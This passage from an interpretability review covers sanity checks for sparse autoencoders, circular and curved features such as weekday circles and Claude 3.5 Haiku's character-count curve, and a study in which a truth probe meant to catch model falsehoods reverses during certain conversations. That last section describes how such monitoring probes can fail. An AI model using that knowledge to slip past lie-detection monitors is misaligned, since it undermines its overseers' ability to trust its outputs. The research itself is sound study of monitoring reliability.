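
The researchers also published randomly chosen latents from the largest model, two per layer. These are the averages for layers 0, 4, 8, 12 and 16:

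| Version | Score | Entropy, layers 0 to 8 | Entropy, layers 12 and 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| Randomised, embeddings kept | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Control | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.57 |

Ten latents per row are too few to say much about the gap of 0.09 between the first two scores. The difference in entropy at layers 12 and 16 is much larger and matches the trend in the full samples.

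Two latents illustrate the difference. In layer 12 of the untrained (step-0) network, one latent fired on "trainers", whether the word meant tennis coaches, medical training devices or running shoes. In layer 8 of the trained network, another latent's strongest activations were all on the word "Development" in phrases such as "Economic Development Authority". The first latent seems to depend only on the token, while the second may also depend on the surrounding words.

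### Two replies

Soon after the first version appeared, other interpretability researchers attributed the result to the scoring. A latent that fires on one token is the easiest kind to describe, and the description is easy to apply, so a dictionary full of such latents will score well.

The revised results largely support this. In the randomised networks, latents that fired on a wider range of tokens (higher entropy) tended to have lower scores. In the trained network this relationship was weaker, and some latents had both high entropy and a high score. These are the latents one would hope to find, but averaging over 100 latents hides them.

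A wrong description can still score highly. One latent in a randomised network fired on "hand", mostly in the phrase "on the other hand", but its description, which refers to body parts and objects held in the hand, scored 0.917. Another fired on "unted", the end of "haunted" and "undaunted". Its description names the letters "ol" instead, but adds that the token often comes at the end of a word, which may explain its score of 0.926.

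The other reply was that a random network's activations still carry the identity of the input token. The residual stream starts as the token's embedding, and a random MLP is still a fixed function, so it adds the same output whenever it receives the same vector. Attention mixes in other tokens, but random attention does not systematically favour the informative ones. The activations for one token can therefore stay close together through many layers. In layer 16 of a randomised network, a latent for the token "record" had an entropy of 0.001 and a score of 0.969.

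The five versions allow a fairly direct test of this explanation. The fully randomised network contains no learned information about words, yet its latents scored about as well as the trained network's, which suggests that a consistent vector for each token is enough for a good score. Trained layers alone don't seem to be enough, because the control keeps all of them and its scores still fell to chance once the tokens no longer had consistent vectors. The control is imperfect, however, because its layers receive inputs unlike any in their training.

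Both replies explain the result, but they don't justify relying on the score. If a latent can score 0.969 because the network passed on a token's identity, a high score is poor evidence that the network computed anything.

### Why random activations are sparse at all

Token identity explains where the names come from, but not why an autoencoder can describe a random network's activations with so few latents. Heap and colleagues consider two hypotheses. The first is that the input is already a sparse mixture of features, and random layers preserve it. Suppose that the input is x = Dz, where the columns of D are feature directions and z lists the strengths, most of them zero. A random matrix W turns this into

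Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but the list of strengths is the same and therefore just as sparse.

Suppose one of three features in two dimensions lies along (0.6, 0.8) and is the only one active, with a strength of 2. The input is then (1.2, 1.6). A random matrix with rows (1, −1) and (2, 1) turns the input into (−0.4, 4) and the feature's direction into (−0.2, 2). The output is 2 times the new direction, so it still has one active feature.

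This algebra doesn't apply to the nonlinear steps in a real layer. The second hypothesis is that random layers strengthen sparse structure or create it. Heap and colleagues generated data from 512 features in 256 dimensions, with an average of five active, and passed it through a random two-layer MLP. They did the same with Gaussian noise of equal mean and variance, then trained autoencoders on the inputs and outputs.

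Before the MLP, the autoencoders could represent the feature data much more sparsely than the noise at the same explained variance. After the MLP, the difference was small because the outputs were fairly sparse regardless of the input. A random MLP also made both real word vectors and the comparison noise easier to represent sparsely. These results support the second hypothesis without ruling out the first, and the researchers leave open which matters more in transformers.

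If a random layer makes sparse structure out of noise, as the second hypothesis holds, that structure has no connection to the text, so no description of the text could predict it. The hypothesis might therefore explain good reconstruction, but the structure that allows features to be named must still come from the input.

### Keeping the network and randomising the dictionary

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did the reverse. They kept the trained language model and fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values, in three ways:

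- With a frozen decoder, the directions stay random, and the encoder learns when to use them.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting point must stay at or above 0.8.
- With a frozen encoder, random weights determine what each latent responds to, and training sets only the firing threshold and the decoder.

The table gives results for batch top-k dictionaries on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents, of which 160 were active on average. "Detection" is the accuracy with which the best single latent identifies a concept, such as the language of a text. For the editing test, the researchers transferred latent values from one word to another, such as from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A perfect edit changes the model's answer for the country Paris is in to Japan but leaves its answer for the language spoken there as French. The editing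 score averages success at changing the targeted fact and at preserving the others.

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Detection | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The automated interpretability score was 0.90 for the fully trained dictionary and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained autoencoders, and that the usual measures therefore can't be used to establish that a dictionary's features are meaningful.

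No single baseline matched the trained dictionaries on every measure. The frozen decoder came closest on detection but was far behind on editing, and the soft-frozen decoder did the opposite. Across all the models and layers tested, with three seeds each, the trained dictionaries were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on variance explained, 21 of 30 on detection and 20 of 30 on editing.

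The soft-frozen decoder can also learn more than its name suggests. A direction that starts perpendicular to a feature can move until it consists of 0.8 times its starting direction plus 0.6 times the feature. Raising the minimum similarity to 0.95 reduces the 0.6 to 0.31, but detection fell only to 0.637 and editing to 0.681, so the dictionary did not need all of that freedom.

When the decoder is frozen, the encoder can still learn when each latent should fire. Interpretability scores and detection both depend on when latents fire, so freezing the encoder is the stricter test of whether nameable latents can arise by chance. Only about 30 per cent of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7, whereas the trained average was 0.90. That is still a large share of latents with plausible descriptions, given that their weights are random.

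The editing test hardly distinguished the dictionaries in layer 19 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, where every version scored between 0.48 and 0.54. An edit that changed nothing would score 0.5, because it would preserve everything.

### What random directions can and cannot do

Random directions can reconstruct activations fairly well because the encoder chooses a different few for each input. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) separates the effect of this choice from the effect of learning the directions, using numerical descriptions of places on the Earth's surface. How much learning contributed depended on the data. In one data set, 16 directions chosen for each input from 1,024 random ones explained 78 per cent of the variance, compared with 70 per cent for the best 16 directions held fixed for all inputs. In another, random directions explained just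 over half the variance, while trained ones explained 91.6 per cent.

Korznikov and colleagues also confirmed that a dictionary can reconstruct activations well with the wrong features. They generated data from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. When the features were equally common, a batch top-k dictionary explained about 67 per cent of the variance but found only three of the 3,200 features, while an ordinary top-k dictionary found 99.9 per cent of them. When some features were much rarer than others, the ordinary top-k dictionary found 43 per cent. The other three types of dictionary found between 7 and 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common features.

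Learned directions can contain useful information even when the dictionary is poor. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) started a slower dictionary learning method from such directions, on data whose underlying variables were known. Agreement with those variables began at 0.87 and reached 0.94 within five rounds. When the method started from random directions, agreement began at 0.30 and took about 50 rounds to reach 0.94.

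### Choosing a null model

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares these results to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. The paper proposes that interpretability researchers run the same analysis on a null model, a network known to lack the mechanism in question, and judge the original finding against that result.

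A latent can fire selectively and be easy to name because of patterns in the text, even if the network has learned nothing. Precision and recall are enough to check whether a latent fires on Arabic script, but checking whether the network has learned to represent Arabic script requires a null model or a causal test.

A suitable null model for the Arabic latent would be a copy of the same transformer with random weights. If a dictionary trained on the copy also had one latent for most of the script, the original latent would be weak evidence about what the transformer learned in training. If the dictionary had only separate latents for individual characters, training would be the likelier explanation. Bricken and colleagues ran a causal test by removing the latent. Removing a latent from a random network could not make it worse at predicting Arabic characters, because it cannot predict them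 to begin with.

A researcher can randomise the whole network, randomise a single block to see whether a finding depends on it, or use a partly trained copy to see when in training the finding appears. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) uses two dictionaries from EleutherAI that were trained with the same data and recipe, one on a small language model and the other on a randomly initialised copy.

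Causal tests also need a comparison, as the soft-frozen dictionary's editing score shows. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) compares interventions on a labelled group of latents with interventions on random groups of the same size from the same layers, using tasks such as naming the capital of the state that contains a given city. If interventions on the random groups changed the answer as often, the labels would not explain the effect.

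*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls correcting such false findings a low bar, because several incompatible explanations of a trained network can fit the same evidence. The "short" latent in Gemma would pass a causal test, but someone who read only its description would not know that it was supplying the letter S.

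## Days of the week and line lengths: features that form curves

A dictionary might contain one latent for each day of the week. The network may have seven separate features, or it may have one circular feature that the dictionary has split into seven latents. The latents would fire on the same words in both cases, so we can't use their precision and recall to determine which is right.

### Finding the circles

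In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to look for features that form curves. They expected an autoencoder to cover a circle with many latents that point in similar directions, so they grouped latents by direction. For layer 7 of GPT-2 small, they sorted about 25,000 latents into 1,000 clusters and looked through roughly half of the clusters.

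For each cluster, they reconstructed activations from that cluster's latents alone, then applied principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of points varies most. In one cluster, the days of the week lay around a circle in calendar order. Two other clusters contained circles, one of months and one of the years of the 20th century. The circles usually appeared in the second and third components because the first reflected how strongly the feature was present, so the shape across all three components is closer to a cone.

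The researchers also found weekday and month circles in Mistral 7B, using a simpler method to cluster the 65,536 latents in its dictionary. "Weekend" lay between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" lay between December and January. They inspected about 2,000 of the clusters and found no other clear example.

A circle takes up two dimensions, but so does any pair of unrelated features. Engels and colleagues call a multi-dimensional feature reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes splits it into simpler parts in one of two ways:

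- The parts are independent. The latitude and longitude of a place are an example, if knowing one tells you nothing about the other.
- The parts never occur together. A set of directions for dog breeds is an example, if only one breed is present at a time.

Real activations rarely meet either condition exactly, so the researchers measured how close each cluster came. For independence, they rotated the plane through 1,000 angles and calculated how much information one coordinate gives about the other. On a circle, each coordinate gives some information about the other at every angle. On a unit circle, for example, y must be 0 when x is 1. For the second condition, they searched for the narrow band that contains the largest share of the points. If two equally common features never occur together, half the points lie on each axis, so a band along one axis contains at least half of them. If the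 points are spread evenly around a circle, no band of the width they used contains more than about 22 per cent.

On a score that combined both measures, the weekday cluster ranked 9th of 1,000, the years 15th and the months 28th. Engels and colleagues don't know whether the other high-scoring clusters are features they failed to interpret. They also point out that the tests are purely statistical, so a high score doesn't show that the network uses the shape.

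### Three days after Monday

Calendar arithmetic gives a network a reason to use a circle. Put Monday at 0 degrees and space the days evenly, 360/7 = 51.4 degrees apart. Adding three days means rotating by 3 × 360/7 = 154.3 degrees, which takes Monday to Thursday. In coordinates, the rotation is

(x, y) → (−0.901x − 0.434y, 0.434x − 0.901y)

With the seven days spaced evenly around a circle, adding three days is a rotation of 154.3 degrees. It moves Monday from (1, 0) to (−0.901, 0.434), which is Thursday's position. The same rotation works across the end of the week. It takes Saturday from 257.1 degrees to 411.4 degrees, which is one full turn plus 51.4 degrees, Tuesday's position.

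No single steering vector could add three days to every day of the week, because moving from Monday to Thursday requires adding (−1.90, 0.43) and moving from Saturday to Tuesday requires (0.85, 1.76).

Engels and colleagues gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", 49 for weekdays and 144 for months. Llama 3 8B got 29 of the weekday questions and 143 of the month questions right, and Mistral 7B got 31 and 125. GPT-2 got 8 and 10, about the same as guessing, even though it also represents weekdays and months as circles. A network can evidently represent the order of the days without being able to calculate with it.

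To test whether the larger models use the circle, the researchers fitted a probe that maps the activation at the day's token to a point on a circle. They replaced the point for one day with the point for another and set the rest of the activation to its average over the prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation. The circle alone therefore carries enough information to change the answer. The test doesn't show that the models normally rely only on the circle, because averaging the rest of the activation removes any other record of the day.

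The researchers also moved Mistral's activations to points inside and outside the circle. Mistral's answer depended mainly on the point's angle around the circle, as expected if later layers use that angle to determine the day.

The plane found by clustering latents worked nearly as well as a plane fitted directly to the prompts. In layer 8, the new day's answer outscored the original one by an average of 2.01 points with the plane from the latents and 2.58 with the fitted plane. When both planes were reused in layer 6, the plane from the latents still gave a lead of 2.32, but the fitted plane gave none. This suggests that the plane from the latents captures something less specific to one layer's prompts.

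None of this shows that the models add by rotating. Mistral's MLPs compute the answer at the last token, and the answers also form a circle there once the separate effects of the starting day and the number of days are subtracted. A rotation would produce that pattern, but so would a memorised table of sums whose answers the model stores on a circle.

Weekday names alone form seven clusters with nothing between them. To test whether the circle is continuous, Engels and colleagues used phrases such as "very late on Monday", similar to Olah's suggestion of midnight on Tuesday. Phrases with "late" lay closer to the next day, and phrases with "early" lay closer to the previous day. This is evidence of a continuous scale, but it comes from layer 30 of Mistral, well after the layers where the interventions worked.

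### Counting the characters in a line

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied a longer scale in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, which Anthropic first published online in October 2025. The paper examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width, such as old emails and source code.

The task is harder for a language model than for a person, because the model receives tokens and can't see the page. It has to work out how many characters the line already contains, how wide the lines are and whether the next word will fit. In one example, the line has 42 characters and the limit is 50. The word "tin" would fit, but "aluminum" needs ten characters with its space and full stop, so the model should start a new line.

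The researchers wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted the line breaks correctly with high probability. To find out how, they used a dictionary of 10 million latents from a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder variant that covers several layers at once.

Ten latents responded smoothly to the number of characters in the line. For example, one fired between about 35 and 55 characters, and another between about 45 and 65. Two or three were active at a time, and the latents for higher counts covered wider ranges. Gurnee and colleagues compare them to place cells, neurons in animal brains that fire when the animal is in a particular location.

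The overlap suggested that the latents were pieces of a curve. To check, the researchers averaged the activations after layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150. Six perpendicular directions captured 95 per cent of the variance among these averages, and within those six dimensions the averages formed a twisting curve. Reconstructions from the ten latents followed the curve closely, with slight kinks near the latents' directions.

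A linear probe would not have revealed the curve. One trained after layer 1 explained 98.5 per cent of the variance in the character count, but a linear probe can succeed whether the count lies along a straight line or along a curve that advances steadily in some direction.

### Comparing the count with the line width

The attention module in each layer has several heads. A head multiplies the current token's vector by one matrix and each earlier token's vector by another. The dot product of the two resulting vectors determines how much information the head copies from that earlier token.

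Haiku also represents the width of the line on a curve, at the tokens for line breaks. Some attention heads, called boundary heads by Gurnee and colleagues, twist the two curves relative to each other so that a count lines up with a slightly larger width. This raises the cosine similarity between the directions for a count and its matching width from at most about 0.25 to nearly 1. The heads then attend strongly to the previous line break when the line is almost full, whatever its width.

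A simplified example shows why a curve helps. Suppose that counts and widths lie on a circle with 2 degrees per character, and that a head rotates the count by 16 degrees. A count of 42 moves from 84 to 100 degrees, where a width of 50 lies, so their cosine is 1. The same head matches a count of 72 with a width of 80, which are also 8 characters apart. If each quantity lay along a single direction, the head could only multiply them. It would get 2,100 for 42 characters out of 50 and 6,000 for 60 out of 100, although the first line is much closer to its end.

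One such circle is too coarse, because the cosine is still 0.96 with 16 characters left instead of eight. On a second circle with 12 degrees per character, and a matching rotation of 96 degrees, the cosine would fall to −0.10. Three such circles would take up six dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues found that this kind of combination of waves describes Haiku's curve almost as well as the best six directions do.

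Spreading the curve over several dimensions makes the similarity between two counts fall, become negative and then rise again as the counts move apart. The researchers call this ringing, and it is a form of the interference that superposition causes. The attention step suppresses most of this interference because it gives far more weight to the largest dot product than to smaller ones.

A single boundary head can't measure the remaining space precisely, so several work together. One of them gives similar outputs when 5 characters are left and when 17 are left. The others have different offsets, and the sum of all the heads' outputs distinguishes every value in the range.

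Later layers represent the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so one linear threshold can separate words that fit on the line from words that don't. On real text, this method ranked a place with a line break above a place without one 91 per cent of the time.

Haiku also computes the count by combining the outputs of many heads. Each head in the first layer makes a rough estimate from the number of tokens since the last line break and the typical length of a token, then corrects it if the tokens are unusually long or short. Each head's output lies almost on a straight line, but the sum of the outputs is curved.

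To test the mechanism, the researchers removed the count's subspace from an early layer. The model's predictions became much worse, but only where the next token was a line break. Removing a random subspace of the same size did not have this effect. They then changed the count at the end of the aluminum example by subtracting the average activation for the true count and adding the average for another. Doing this in the six dimensions alone was enough to change whether Haiku predicted a line break.

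The third test used the string "@@", a separator in records of code changes. Some of the counting heads attend to it in those records instead of to the previous line break. Inserting it into the example's ordinary prose, without changing the length of the line, disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 other two-character strings the researchers tried had only a moderate effect. The few that were strongly disruptive mostly came from code or served as separators.

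### Why a dictionary cuts a curve into pieces

The sparsity penalty explains why an autoencoder represents a curve with a row of latents. If latents are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, the two on either side of a point can reconstruct it exactly. Their activations add up to 1 if the point lies on a latent's direction, and to more than 1 if it lies in between. The table gives the average of this sum over the whole circle.

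| Latents | Spacing | Average sum of activations |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 1.27 |
| 8 | 45° | 1.05 |
| 16 | 22.5° | 1.01 |

Adding latents lowers the penalty, though the gains soon become small. Each latent is inactive over most of the circle, so it looks like a detector for one thing. These figures assume an ideal encoder, whereas a real one with a single ReLU per latent can only approximate the activations required. Engels and colleagues saw the same behaviour when they trained autoencoders on points from a circle. With two latents, both were active on every point, but with ten, the latents spread out around the circle and only some were active at once.

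The position of the latents is arbitrary, because rotating all eight latents in the table by 22.5 degrees leaves the reconstruction error and the penalty unchanged. Both dictionaries describe a point at 30 degrees exactly, but they use different latents. The original uses those at 0 and 45 degrees, with strengths of 0.37 and 0.71, and the rotated one uses those at 22.5 and 67.5 degrees, with strengths of 0.86 and 0.18.

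If these dictionaries came from two seeds, a comparison would count their latents as shared because matched latents have a cosine similarity of 0.92, even though they respond to different ranges. Two tilings of a higher-dimensional surface can differ more, so latents might not reappear even when their subspace does.

Latents divide Haiku's character count into ranges less arbitrarily than they divide the circle in the toy example. Gurnee and colleagues compared dictionaries of three sizes and found latents with very similar ranges in all of them. They suggest that the start of the line acts as an anchor, since a count can't fall below zero. A circle has no starting point, which would explain the difference.

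In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) warn that a larger dictionary might keep dividing the same curve more finely instead of finding new features. That didn't happen with the character count, although some latents did split. Three of them covered roughly the same range of counts, but one responded more strongly to long lines and another to lines that were nearly full. This result is reassuring, but it covers only one curve in one model, and curves without a natural starting point may behave differently.

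### A local description or a hidden variable

Gurnee and colleagues regard the latents and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing. The ten latents are enough to reconstruct the curve, and a set of weights between latents can describe what a boundary head does.

The latents also made the discovery possible. The researchers had first tried probes and interventions without them and made little progress. They didn't yet know that the model treats the current count and the line width as separate quantities, or that it stores the width only at line breaks. Goodfire reached a similar conclusion with an autoencoder trained on artificial shapes such as doughnuts, spheres and Möbius strips. No single latent covered a whole curved shape, but a group of latents could reconstruct one.

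On the other hand, a reader who looks at latents one at a time could easily miss the variable. Before testing the latents on artificial text, the line-break researchers had found dozens that seemed vaguely related to line breaks but couldn't tell how they differed. Gurnee and colleagues call the added complexity of an explanation that stops at the latents a "complexity tax". If ten latents represent the count and ten the width, a head's comparison of the two becomes a table of 100 weights, whereas on the curves it is a twist by a fixed offset.

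A label such as "35 to 55 characters" may describe one latent accurately without indicating that the neighbouring latents belong to the same scale. Suppressing that latent to remove the model's information about the count would leave its neighbours active, and the model could still use them to estimate the count roughly.

How much information the latents leave out depends on the quantity they represent. Ordinary text mostly refers to weekdays by seven names, so seven latents would lose little except the order of the days. When ten latents cover 150 counts, a list of the active latents gives only a range, and the exact value depends on their relative strengths. The latents seem adequate for estimating where a token lies on a scale, but explaining a calculation that depends on distance or order requires the curve.

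### Other quantities with an order

In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) looked for similar curves in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3-4B. They averaged the activations for each value of a quantity and counted the principal components needed to capture 90 per cent of the variance among the averages. They also trained probes to predict the value from individual tokens.

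| Quantity | Components needed | Best probe result on new tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of nested brackets | 1 | 53–57% correct |
| Column in a table | 1 | 98–100% correct |
| Indentation of Python code | 2–3 | 94–95% correct |
| Row in a table | 1–4 | 75–82% correct |
| Size of a number (power of ten) | 4–5 | 54–69% of variance explained |

Bassi and Tomar regard the results for brackets and table columns as replications of the character-count curve. But if one component captures over 90 per cent of the variance, the averages lie close to a straight line, and an ordinary direction would describe them well. Haiku's curve, by contrast, needed six components to capture 95 per cent of the variance.

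The bracket result has another weakness. In layer 8 of the smaller Gemma model, the averages for bracket depths 2 to 10 pointed in nearly the same direction, and only depth 0 was clearly different. The main component may therefore mostly distinguish text outside brackets from text inside them. The probes were also at least 99 per cent accurate on their training tokens, so the much lower figure in the table means they had largely learned shortcuts.

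The clearest failure was the size of a number, for which the averages showed no orderly progression. In the smaller Gemma model, 12 of the 20 latents examined in one layer responded selectively to certain sizes, but their activations varied erratically from one size to the next. The information was nevertheless concentrated in a few dimensions. For every quantity tested this way, swapping three such dimensions between tokens with different values reduced the probe's accuracy at least 28 times as much as swapping three random ones. This test didn't measure whether the models' own outputs depended on those dimensions.

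Bassi and Tomar tentatively suggest, based on four tasks, that clean curves appear when the value can be read from the token itself, and that representations are messier when the model must combine information from several positions. The character count is a counterexample, since it depends on every token since the last line break but still has a clean curve in Haiku. Gurnee and colleagues suspect instead that representations are crisp when a model performs a task well. They also found curves for the rows and columns of large tables in Haiku, whereas results for table rows were mixed in the smaller models.

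Models with similar probe results can use different mechanisms. On a scale where 0 means that a head preserves the relative distances between values, the strongest head for indentation scored 0.80 in Qwen and 0.21 and 0.33 in the two Gemma models. The Qwen heads largely kept the indentation values in order, as the boundary heads in Haiku do. Qwen's heads also strongly rearranged number sizes, but did not preserve their order.

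In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) found curves for something more abstract, a model's estimate of a probability distribution. They gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the probabilities it assigned to the next number closely matched the distribution. Its activations lay along one smooth curve for lists with different means and along another for lists with different spreads.

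The researchers trained probes for nine means between 300 and 700, and the probes reached 99 per cent accuracy in the last layer. Probes for neighbouring means were similar, and a weighted combination of the probes for 300 and 400 approximated the one for 350. But a probe trained to tell 300 from 350 performed worse the higher the means were, as we would expect if the relevant direction changes along the curve.

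The curve also matters for steering. Sarfati and colleagues took activations for a mean of 300 and tried to move them to 500 by adding half the difference between the average activations for 700 and 300. The model's predictions centred on the right mean but became much too spread out. Moving along the curve kept the spread closer to its original value. This is because a straight path between two points on a curve leaves the curve. On a circle, for example, the midpoint of a straight line between two points 90 degrees apart is only 0.71 of the radius from the centre. The number lists are artificial, but the same problem could affect any steering vector that connects two points on a curve.

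### Methods that search for subspaces

Engels and colleagues had to group latents after training to recover circles, whereas Goodfire's block-sparse featurizers build the groups in from the start. *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, by Fel, Kowal and Byun, describes three versions. In the simplest, an encoder assigns several values to each block of directions, and the method keeps the blocks whose values form the longest vectors.

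Suppose three blocks have the values (3, −4), (1, 1) and (0, 2), so their lengths are 5, 1.41 and 2. If the method keeps one block, it keeps the longest, (3, −4), with both its values. Values can be negative because there is no ReLU. One block of two directions could then represent the weekday circle. The block would be active for every weekday, and its two values would give the position on the circle.

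Fel and colleagues first tested the method on artificial activations made by adding points from known shapes. It recovered the shapes much better than a sparse autoencoder did, even when they compared a single block with the autoencoder's best set of the same number of latents. They then applied it to DINOv3, a vision model, and Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator. According to *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), the technical paper on the method, all three versions of the method described activations more compactly than methods based on single directions.

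Most blocks in DINOv3 had between two and four effective dimensions, although each had room for 16. This was measured by stable rank, which is the total variance divided by the variance along the direction that varies most. A block can use more directions than its stable rank. For example, variances of 4, 2, 1 and 1 along four directions give a stable rank of 2. Stable rank also doesn't measure how many quantities vary, since a single quantity such as the character count can curve through six dimensions. Fel and colleagues suggest that the numbers are low because images depict a three-dimensional world, in which case text might give different numbers.

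They also returned to InceptionV1's curve neurons, each of which responds to a particular angle. One block represented all the angles as a continuous range. This is compatible with Cammarata's claim that individual neurons are readable, because each curve neuron has one clear function. But a list of those functions would still treat positions on one scale as separate features.

Training with block sparsity will produce blocks even if the network has only single directions, and a block might combine unrelated features that never occur together. The irreducibility tests could help detect such cases. Fel and colleagues, who tested image models, describe any method of this kind as a hypothesis about how representations are structured, and they doubt that blocks will suit every type of model. Haiku's character count would be a useful test on a language model, because researchers already know what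 shape the method should find.

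## A truth direction that flips during a conversation

Researchers who fit a direction or a curve to a network's activations usually assume that it will keep its meaning in text they haven't tried. This is a large assumption for truth, because researchers tend to fit truth probes on short, isolated statements, while a probe meant to catch a model's falsehoods has to work deep into a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a truth probe does so in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. After a few turns on certain topics, their probe ranked false answers above true ones.

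### Fitting the direction

The main experiments used Google's Gemma 3 27B. The researchers had a language model write yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and then rewrite each one so that the opposite answer was correct. "Yes" was right half the time, so a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting the word. They gave Gemma each question twice, once answered "Yes" and once "No", and recorded the residual stream at the answer, so the data include answers that Gemma would not have produced on its own.

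They trained a linear probe on 90 per cent of these generic questions to predict whether an answer was factual. To summarise how well the probe separated answers, they used a margin:

margin = Σ [φ(question, correct answer) − φ(question, wrong answer)]

Here φ is the probe's score, which is higher for answers on the factual side. A negative margin means the wrong answer scores higher than the correct one. Suppose the correct answer to a question scores 3 and the wrong one −2, which gives a margin of 5. If the scores later change to −3 and −1, the margin is −2. The ranking has reversed, but with a threshold of 0 the probe would now classify both answers as false.

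The researchers told Gemma it was "opposite day" and gave it two example questions with wrong answers. By the third turn, the first version of the direction ranked false answers to new science questions above true ones. A direction for ethics flipped too. The probe may have learned to recognise the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. The researchers therefore trained a new probe on questions with and without the opposite-day prompt, always labelling answers by whether they were actually true.

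### What moved and what did not

Lampinen and colleagues then tested the new direction in two conversations. One was a published exchange about whether a model is conscious. In the other, written by a language model, the assistant explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. Gemma had produced neither conversation, but the researchers replayed both as though it had.

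In both conversations, the direction still ranked answers to generic questions correctly but reversed on questions about the topic. The researchers report margins rather than the number of statements that changed sides. The table shows the percentage of answers Gemma itself got right, which gives a rough idea of the scale.

| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
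| General facts | 99.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 36.4 | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8 | not tested | 0 |

The question sets seem to be small, since 86.4 and 36.4 per cent would be 19 and 8 questions out of 22. The chakra questions are the better test, because the right answers to questions about a model's consciousness are disputed. The line between generic and topical questions isn't sharp, since Gemma also made more mistakes on questions about its own identity after the conversation in which the assistant calls itself a god.

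The direction reversed in much the same way without the replay, when the researchers gave Gemma the user's side of the consciousness conversation and let it generate its own replies. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the direction flipped back and forth with the speaker. Stories had much less effect. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun hardly moved the direction, and one about a language model becoming conscious moved it only somewhat more.

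The reversal appeared at the first layers where the probe could detect factuality, about a third of the way through the network, and lasted through the later layers. It was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and nearly absent in the 4-billion-parameter one. Qwen3 14B showed the opposite-day flip, but it answered the consciousness questions at about chance even without a conversation, so the researchers couldn't test it on the rest.

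Steering required a direction that acts before the model answers, so the researchers fitted a separate one at the token just before the answer to predict whether the answer would be "Yes". Adding this direction in an empty prompt pushed Gemma towards "Yes". It had the same effect after the consciousness conversation, but it pushed Gemma towards "No" after the chakra conversation.

### Three explanations

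After the flip, the model may represent different content as true while the direction keeps its meaning. Or the direction's meaning may have changed. A third possibility is that the direction never represented truth, because the probe learned something that usually accompanies truth but didn't in these conversations. These explanations imply different results if researchers look for a better direction or steer along the old one.

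| Explanation | Does another direction rank the topic's answers correctly after the conversation? | Effect of steering along the old direction |
|---|---|---|
| Different content | No | Same before and after |
| Different meaning | Yes, but it fails before the conversation | Changes |
| A correlate | Yes, and it also works before the conversation | Same before and after, but acts on the correlate |

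Researchers looking for another direction would have to train a probe on many conversations and test it on others. Otherwise the probe could learn to treat claims about chakras as an exception.

Researchers have found a clear case of a probe tracking a correlate of truth. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple affirmative statements separated true from false almost perfectly by layer 4. On negated statements, the same probes in layers 4 to 10 ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. A probe that responds to whether "Paris" and "France" belong together would behave like this, because it would score "Paris is not in France" as true. The flip disappeared in the middle layers, but in Gemma it lasted through the later layers, so reading the network too early can't explain it.

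General facts stayed stable, which is evidence against a complete change in the direction's meaning. Training on opposite-day prompts rules out the possibility that the direction tracks the answer an explicit instruction to invert would call for, but the direction could still track the answer the character in the conversation would give. That would explain why it followed the speaker in the argument and barely moved after stories, which give the model no part to play. Lampinen and colleagues also favour role-play as an explanation over a change in what the model believes.

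It is hard to tell from the existing data whether the probe measures truth or what the character would say, because the character had no reason to answer generic questions wrongly. A more decisive experiment would train the probe on role-plays in which characters sincerely assert false general facts, then test it on the chakra conversation. The reversed steering effect is the best evidence for a change of meaning, but it involves a different direction at a different token and occurred in only one of the two conversations.

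### Directions whose content comes from the prompt

A direction can also keep the same function while standing for different things in different prompts. In *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, Zhou (2026) gave models lists such as "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear." and measured how the state at the end of the prompt changed when the question switched from Alice to Bob. Zhou averaged these changes over many lists to get a steering vector for moving from the first fact to the second, with similar vectors for other positions.

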